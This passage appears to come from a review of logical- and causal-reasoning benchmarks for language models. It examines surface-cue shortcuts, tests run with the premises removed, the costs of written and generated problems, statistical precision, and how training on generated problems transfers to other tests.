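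*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for concern about CLADDER, a generated benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, which is not a purely logical subject. A program computes each answer from a causal graph and some probabilities. Many questions ask whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely, and comparing the first two probabilities in the text almost always gives the answer.

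Clarke and colleagues generated nearly 10,000 new questions so that models couldn't recall leaked answers. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question, its first two numbers and the presence of words like "increase". It scored 87%, compared with 93.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned on.

They then deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, which a formal solution needs. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even when they deleted probabilities, making the answers impossible to calculate, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a separate causal benchmark with similar wording, every commercial model they tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

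Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data in their training. World knowledge is another possible explanation, because many of the stories concern familiar causes and effects. The models also don't seem to use every available cue. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question is phrased with "not". The random forest got all of these questions right, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7%, even with reasoning. The experiments do show that a high score on CLADDER is poor evidence of causal reasoning. A logic benchmark with a public generator could have the same weakness.

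### Two surface cues in JustLogic

Chen and colleagues looked for such cues in their own benchmark, JustLogic, which puts real sentences into logical frames. They found two that help to identify Unknown statements. One is word overlap, since only True and False statements take their content from the premises. The longest run of words that a statement shares with the premises averages more than 10 words for True and False statements, but 2.5 for Unknown ones.

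The other cue is the wording of the statement itself. The generator puts 94.2% of True statements and 99.1% of False ones into a stock phrase, such as "The claim that … holds true". It does this for only 37.9% of Unknown statements and leaves the rest of them as plain sentences.

A rule that does no reasoning can exploit the first cue. It answers Unknown if the statement's content doesn't occur in the premises. Otherwise, it answers False if the statement contains a negation and True if it doesn't. The negation check works because the generator negates only 30% of its conclusions, so True statements usually have no negation and False ones usually do.

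This rule scores 79.6% on the test set. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested, scored 88.8%, and seven of the ten scored lower than the rule. To reach 79.6%, the rule uses the generator's record of which sentence each letter stands for. With only the text, it scores 71.8%. Another rule, which uses the wording of the statement and ignores the premises, scores 66.4%.

To estimate how much the models benefited, Chen and colleagues rescored them on the problems that the 79.6% rule gets wrong. They also rescored them on only the True and False problems (accuracies in per cent):

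| | All problems | Label True or False | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
| Human participants | 73.0 | 67.9 | 77.8 |

GPT-5.5 scored 5.6 points lower on questions where the rule fails, and Llama3-70B scored 15.5 points lower. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the cues inflate weaker models' scores substantially but the strongest model's score very little. The human participants did better on the questions where the rule fails, but there were only 18 participants, and each answered seven questions.

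The losses may overstate how much the models relied on the cues. About nine in ten of the problems the rule gets wrong are True or False, and weaker models do badly on those anyway because they answer Unknown too often. GPT-4o-mini, for example, got 94.3% of the Unknown problems right but only 25.3% of the True ones. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B did slightly better on the problems the rule gets wrong than on all True and False problems, so they don't seem to have used negation as a cue. DeepSeek R1 did eight points worse, but on only about 70 problems.

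It is harder to tell whether the models used the overlap in content to recognise Unknown problems, because a model that looks for a proof and fails to find one will also answer Unknown. Chen and colleagues gave two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B, each statement with the premises of a different problem. The models scored 35% and 37%, about what they would get by always answering Unknown. They can't have been relying on the stock phrases, which would still have given them about 66%. But swapping the premises also removes the overlap, so the experiment can't show whether the models used it on the original problems.

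The generator could avoid the first cue by taking Unknown statements from the premises. For example, if the only premise is "either doors are solids or Japan is in Asia", then "doors are solids" is Unknown. The generator would also have to use stock phrases equally often for every label and negate half of its conclusions.

### Answering with the premises removed

For written benchmarks, the main concern is that a model may already know the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 only the question and the answer options and telling it to use what it knew. If knowledge doesn't help, the score should be close to chance. Their first prompt also told GPT-4 to spread its answers roughly equally over the options, and they later repeated the test without that instruction.

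| Benchmark | Chance (%) | GPT-4 without premises (%) | Distance from chance (points) | Distance with the changed prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25.0 | 52.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| FOLIO | 33.3 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| ProofWriter | 33.3 | 37.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| JustLogic | 33.3 | 33.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

With either prompt, scores on the two expert-written benchmarks are further from chance than scores on the two generated ones. Llama3-70B gave similar results, scoring 48.3% on LogiQA 2.0, 43.3% on FOLIO and 39.0% on JustLogic under the first prompt. JustLogic's near-chance score therefore depends on the model and the prompt, but its scores are much closer to chance than LogiQA 2.0's in every case.

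GPT-4's score of 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0 would mean that it knew about 36% of the answers, if it guessed evenly among the options on the rest. The same calculation gives 10% for FOLIO, where GPT-4 scored 40.0%. That estimate may be too high, since always answering True scores 38.5% on FOLIO's test set, and a slight preference for True could explain much of GPT-4's score.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people tend to write conclusions whose labels match the facts. FOLIO's reviewers encouraged this by correcting stories that conflicted with known facts. One FOLIO conclusion is about whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, and a model can label it without reading the story.

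When the premises are missing, models can use cues in the answer options as well as knowledge. Wrong options in a multiple-choice exam may differ from right ones in length, tone or strength of wording. ReClor's test set has an easy part, made up of questions that models can solve from the options alone, and a hard part with the rest (*Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension*, 2024). Separate scores for the two parts show how much a model depends on such cues.

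Chung and colleagues instead kept the premises but told GPT-3.5 to answer without any logical reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0, but fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on DivLogicEval. They take this as a sign that DivLogicEval depends more on logic than the other two benchmarks. The evidence is weak, because the changes are small and, as they note, an instruction can't fully stop a model from reasoning.

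A benchmark can contain shortcuts even if a language model scores poorly on it without the premises. With the premises removed, GPT-4 scored 33.7% on JustLogic, while a simple classifier that Chen and colleagues had trained on other JustLogic statements scored 63.2%. The classifier had learned which wordings go with which label, whereas GPT-4 had only its general knowledge and a few examples.

### Whether realistic content is a flaw

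World knowledge is a confounder if the aim is to measure deduction alone. But people who ask a model about a contract or a medical guideline want it to combine the text with what it knows, and problems in which doors are not solids don't test that. Chen and colleagues accept that reasoning and knowledge belong together in practice, but they aim to make deduction measurable separately. They add that people often need to judge whether an argument supports its conclusion regardless of the facts, for example when listening to a debater.

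Some failures show up only with realistic content, so a benchmark with invented words would miss them. Suppose a parcel is either in Lyon or in France, and it is not in France. Applying the disjunctive syllogism mechanically gives the conclusion that it is in Lyon, but anyone who knows that Lyon is in France will see that something is wrong. *RULEBREAKERS* (2024) tests models on cases like this, where formal rules and human-like reasoning lead to different conclusions. Most of the models did worse on these cases than on ordinary ones, and some, including a version of GPT-4o, seemed to apply logical rules too rigidly.

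A benchmark can use the same logical structures with true, false and invented content, as PrOntoQA does. The difference in performance between the versions then measures how much knowledge helps or interferes. Chen and colleagues compared JustLogic questions whose conclusions are true in the real world with those whose conclusions are not, and found no consistent difference in performance across five models. They told the models to ignore prior knowledge, so the result may not hold when users don't give that instruction.

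### Checks that any builder can run

The easiest check is to count the labels and report the score for always giving the most common one, which is a better baseline than dividing 100% by the number of options. Balancing the labels within each set of premises, by including True, False and Unknown conclusions for each set, is better still, because features of the premises alone, such as their length or subject, then can't predict the label.

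Benchmark builders should run two tests with the premises removed. Testing a strong language model shows how many problems can be answered from general knowledge, and training a classifier on part of the benchmark shows whether the wording of the conclusions predicts the answers. The classifier test would be worth running on QMFOL because its True and False conclusions have different logical forms.

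Another check is to predict answers from surface features of the whole problem, such as words, lengths and counts. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that classifiers using only single words and pairs of adjacent words could predict the answers to many multiple-choice benchmarks. A benchmark that passes such a check may still be predictable from features the classifier didn't have. Clarke and colleagues report that the 2024 paper ranked CLADDER among the least vulnerable benchmarks, but that their own random forest reached 87% on it once its features included comparisons between the numbers in a question. They recommend publishing a simple trained model's score alongside the language models' scores, unless the benchmark's builder can keep the generator and its output private.

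A generator can also prevent some cues from arising, but only those its builder has thought of. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses new random strings as predicates in every problem and shuffles the premises and answer options. Its program makes a conclusion unprovable by corrupting one premise of the proof, chosen at random so that the position of the change doesn't give away the answer.

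SimpleLogic suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the cue in advance. Benchmark builders can generate the same kind of problem by a second method, match the two sets for depth and size, and compare the scores. For a written benchmark, a second group of writers could produce new stories under the same rules. If people who know logic find the two sets equally hard, a much lower score on the new set would suggest that the model had learned patterns specific to the first program or group of writers.

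## What each approach costs and how far it scales

A second set of written stories would cost about as much as the first. Han and colleagues spent 980 hours on FOLIO's 1,430 conclusions and 487 stories, which is about 41 minutes per conclusion or two hours per story. If we also count the roughly 2,400 premises, each sentence and its formula took about 15 minutes. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the labour would cost $19,600, or about $14 per conclusion.

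RuleTaker's five datasets contain 500,000 questions. Writing that many at FOLIO's rate would take one full-time worker about 170 years. A generator produces each extra question with almost no extra work, but somebody has to write and debug the program first, and every new kind of problem needs more code. For *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) assembled 35 types of logic puzzle for training models. They wrote their own generators for 33 of them, partly because almost none of the existing benchmarks had a public generator. They also wrote a separate answer-checking program for each type.

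### Paying a language model to write the text

The closest published figure for logic comes from *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025). Its dataset, SoLT, rewords logic problems in more varied language. Generating SoLT took about two million tokens and cost $27.21 at GPT-4's prices. Measuring accuracy on SoLT and on the original problems cost $161.08, about six times as much.

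Longer texts cost more. *Context Is Not Comprehension* (2025) hides nested calculations in stories of about 10,000 tokens. Its 1,000 stories cost about $1,500, including validation by models. Checking can also cost more than writing. In one stage of building *SLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models summarise computer incident logs, using GPT-5.2 cost $130.61 for writing and $249.37 for verifying. Neither benchmark tests entailment, but builders who use round-trip checks also pay for every check and rewrite.

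Even at $1.50, a QMFOL problem costs about a ninth of the assumed labour cost of a FOLIO conclusion, but it is less than a tenth as long as a FOLIO story. The saving shrinks if people review every problem, since a logician who spent ten minutes on each one at $20 an hour would add $3.33, more than twice the cost of generating it. Most builders inspect only a small sample, as Zheng and colleagues did with 50 of QMFOL's problems, and accept some uncertainty about the rest.

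### What a larger benchmark buys

A benchmark score is an estimate of how a model would do on all problems of the same kind, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent problems right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 85%, this gives:

| Number of problems | Margin of error (points either way) |
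|---|---|
| 203 (about the size of FOLIO's validation split) | 4.9 |
| 1,050 | 2.2 |
| 2,880 (QMFOL) | 1.3 |

Halving the margin of sampling error takes four times as many problems. Experts working at FOLIO's rate would need almost 2,000 hours to write 2,880 conclusions. With 500,000 questions the margin would be only 0.1 points, but if 1% of the labels are wrong, they can shift a score by up to a point however large the benchmark is.

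A larger benchmark also makes it easier to tell whether one model is better than another. Suppose two models answer the same 203 problems, and on 20 of them only one model is right. If the first model is right on 13 of those and the second on 7, the first leads by about three percentage points, but 20 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. On 2,880 problems, the same proportions would give a split of about 184 to 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

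### Why the raw counts overstate the information

The formula assumes that problems are independent, but in both kinds of benchmark they are related. The conclusions in FOLIO's validation split come from only 73 stories, and a model that misreads one premise may get several conclusions wrong. If a model always got either all or none of a story's conclusions right, the margin would be 8.2 points instead of 4.9. The true margin is between these two figures.

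Generated problems can overlap much more than expert-written ones. A RuleTaker theory of depth 5 yields up to 24 questions, and every rule in the dataset uses one of three sentence patterns. Another 100,000 questions would measure performance on those patterns more precisely but would not test any others.

QMFOL has 16 combinations of depth and width, three labels and three random seeds, which makes 144 basic problems. Each problem apparently appears in 20 versions, one for each combination of four topics and five distractor counts. If a model got either all 20 versions of a problem right or all 20 wrong, the margin of error would be 5.8 points instead of 1.3. This is a worst case because the versions differ in difficulty, but QMFOL's overall score may not be much more precise than that of a written benchmark a tenth of its size.

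The overlap is useful for other comparisons. When the same basic problem appears with and without distractors, harder logic in one set can't explain a difference in accuracy.

### What control over difficulty shows

Problems in an expert-written benchmark can be sorted by reasoning depth afterwards, but the deeper ones usually differ in other ways. In FOLIO, 28.7% of the conclusions need five or more steps, and most of the longer problems are in the HybLogic subset, which also has different subjects and sentence structures from the rest. With the synthetic benchmark QMFOL, Zheng and colleagues could change depth, width and distractors one at a time.

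Accuracy fell by 9 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 13 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from the easiest combination (depth and width both 5) to the hardest (both 20). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort stayed about level. Each combination has 180 problems, but these seem to be versions of only nine basic ones. One unusually hard basic problem could lower a combination's score by up to 11 points, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain.

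The results for distractors are firmer, because each level uses the same 144 basic problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 576 problems per level:

| Model | No distractors | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 87.9 |
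| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 92.4 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 69.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 50.4 |

Qwen3.5-27B scores almost five points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking without distractors but about two points lower with 20 distractors, a reversal that a single average would not show.

Twenty distractors also add about 600 tokens to a problem, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the extra length caused the decline. They added 600 tokens of unimportant filler to the problems without distractors. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7% with the filler, almost the same as without it, but 50.4% with the distractor rules, so the decline came from the irrelevant rules rather than the length.

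Some answers changed from wrong to right when distractors were present, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking. But each model answered each problem only once, and answers can vary from run to run, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

SLR-Bench, by Helff and colleagues, arranges about 19,000 problems in 20 levels. At the first level, a model sees one eastbound and one westbound train and must find a rule that separates them, such as "an eastbound train has a long car". At the last level, it sees 32 trains and the rule has five conditions. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, solved 99% of the problems in the lowest five levels and 45% in the highest five, while GPT-4o fell from 93% to zero. The levels measure how far a model can get, but they can't isolate why it fails, because the number of trains, the vocabulary and the length of the rule all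 increase across the levels. Each level also has only 50 test problems, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Large, hard benchmarks are also expensive to run. Testing OpenAI's o1 on SLR-Bench's 1,000 test problems cost Helff and colleagues $365. On QMFOL, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 12,500 tokens per problem, or 36 million for the whole benchmark.

### Replacing problems that have leaked

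*Generating Domain Specific Natural Language SAT Reasoning Datasets* (Patra, Ramani and colleagues) gives two reasons for generating problems automatically. Experts' time is expensive, and public datasets end up in models' training data, so researchers keep needing new ones. Replacing just FOLIO's validation split would take about 140 hours at the original rate. Keeping some problems private, as with FOLIO's test split, delays the need for a replacement.

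With a generator, making a new test set may take only computing time, but the generator can run out of distinct problems. Helff and colleagues wanted 1,000 training problems for each level of SLR-Bench, but the first three levels had so few distinct problems that they got only 26, 234 and 793. Making the rules longer and the trains more varied solves this, and the number of possible problems at the highest level has more than 900 digits.

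New problems prevent a model from recalling old answers, but it can train on other problems from the same generator. Liu and colleagues confirmed that none of their training puzzles was identical to a problem in their test benchmarks. However, some of those benchmarks contain the same types of puzzle, so a model could still have learned methods that suit them.

### What happens when models train on the generator

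Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on SynLogic by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It solved 44.4% of new SynLogic puzzles, compared with 9.0% for the standard instruction-following version of the same model. It scored 9.5 points higher than the standard version on KOR-Bench but 4.4 points lower on BBEH, two outside collections of reasoning tasks. The 32-billion-parameter model improved by 7.5 points on KOR-Bench, 8 on BBEH and 41 on SynLogic.

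The way a model trains matters as much as what it trains on. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* compares several methods on the same generator, ScaleLogic, in which a model picks the one provable conclusion out of four. One method trains the model to imitate correct proofs, and another rewards only correct final answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B, a small model:

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | ZebraLogic | Maths and science average |
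|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| Imitating proofs | 97.3 | 4.1 | 24.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 90.3 | 75.1 | 55.7 |
| Random rewards | 32.2 | 61.5 | 48.1 |

The model that imitated proofs would look like an excellent reasoner on new problems from the generator, despite having become much worse at almost everything else. In an audit of its correct answers, 98.2% of the steps followed from the premises, so it had learned real deduction rather than a shortcut, but only in a very narrow setting. It scored well below chance on ZebraLogic and on one of the four-option science tests, so part of the drop probably came from failing to answer in the required form.

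The model that received rewards for correct answers improved on every test. At similar depths, training on problems with only "if … then" raised the maths and science average by 0.5 points, while adding "and", "or", "not" and "all" raised it by 8.1. However, none of these outside tests is an expert-written logic benchmark.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains models on ProverQA and tests them on FOLIO. The model must state which premises and earlier steps each new step depends on, and a solver checks whether the step follows. Only steps that contribute to the final answer receive credit for it. Accuracy on FOLIO rose from 88.9% to 90.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.7% to 62.8% for the weaker Qwen2.5-7B.

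Those percentages are consistent with a subset of only 51 FOLIO problems, each answered three times. If that subset was used, Qwen3-8B gained three correct answers out of 153, which could easily be chance, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 20. The models received the premises as formulas as well as in English, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether training on generated text helps a model interpret prose.

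After training on SLR-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B solved 56% of the problems in the benchmark's second-easiest group of levels, up from 10%. Its score on the civil service questions in LogiQA rose only from 30.1% to 31.0%. That gain would be within the margin of error even if the test had used all 8,678 questions. On LogiQA 2.0, its score rose from 34.3% to 39.4%. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that training on ProverQA raised scores on FOLIO by five points, while training on ProofWriter lowered them by a large amount.

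Gains can also carry over to written questions outside logic. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on template-generated questions about fictional people and places. The models improved consistently on real-world questions that require combining several facts, though the training data contained no facts that would help answer them.

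Training on generated logic problems can improve performance on expert-written ones, but usually by much less than on new problems from the same generator. A high score on a newly generated set is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer discloses whether the model was trained on problems from that generator or a similar one.

Benchmark builders can respond by making the problems deeper. In ScaleLogic's richest setting, even the models trained at the greatest depths fell to chance at about three times their training depth. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy also grew roughly in proportion to D^2.6, where D is the depth, so doubling the depth takes about six times as many steps, while the builder only has to change a parameter. When the problems use only "if … then", the exponent is 1.05, and doubling the depth takes about twice as many steps.

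Greater depth is still hard for larger models that haven't had this training. In 2026, six such models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-397B, all did worse on ScaleLogic as depth increased from 4 to 32. Each depth had only 30 problems, too few to show exactly where each model began to fail.

### Which kinds of difficulty are cheap to add

A generator can easily add steps, alternatives, distractors and larger search spaces, so ZebraLogic's method can produce harder puzzles even when models score near-perfectly on the published ones. Human writers need much more time to make the same changes. At FOLIO's average of 15 minutes per sentence, adding 20 distractor rules to one story would take about five hours. Long arguments are also hard to invent, and HybLogic and HyperLogic both gave their writers automated help with them.

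Human writers can more easily make the wording of a problem harder. Someone can replace "if" with "unless" in seconds, or write a rule whose scope depends on the sentence before it. Checking the logical formula for the new sentence takes longer, but nobody has to write a program that produces such sentences reliably. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that real-world diversity and ambiguity are difficult to include in generated tasks. A language model can supply some of that variety for a dollar or two per problem, but the more freely it writes, the more of its sentences a person has to check.
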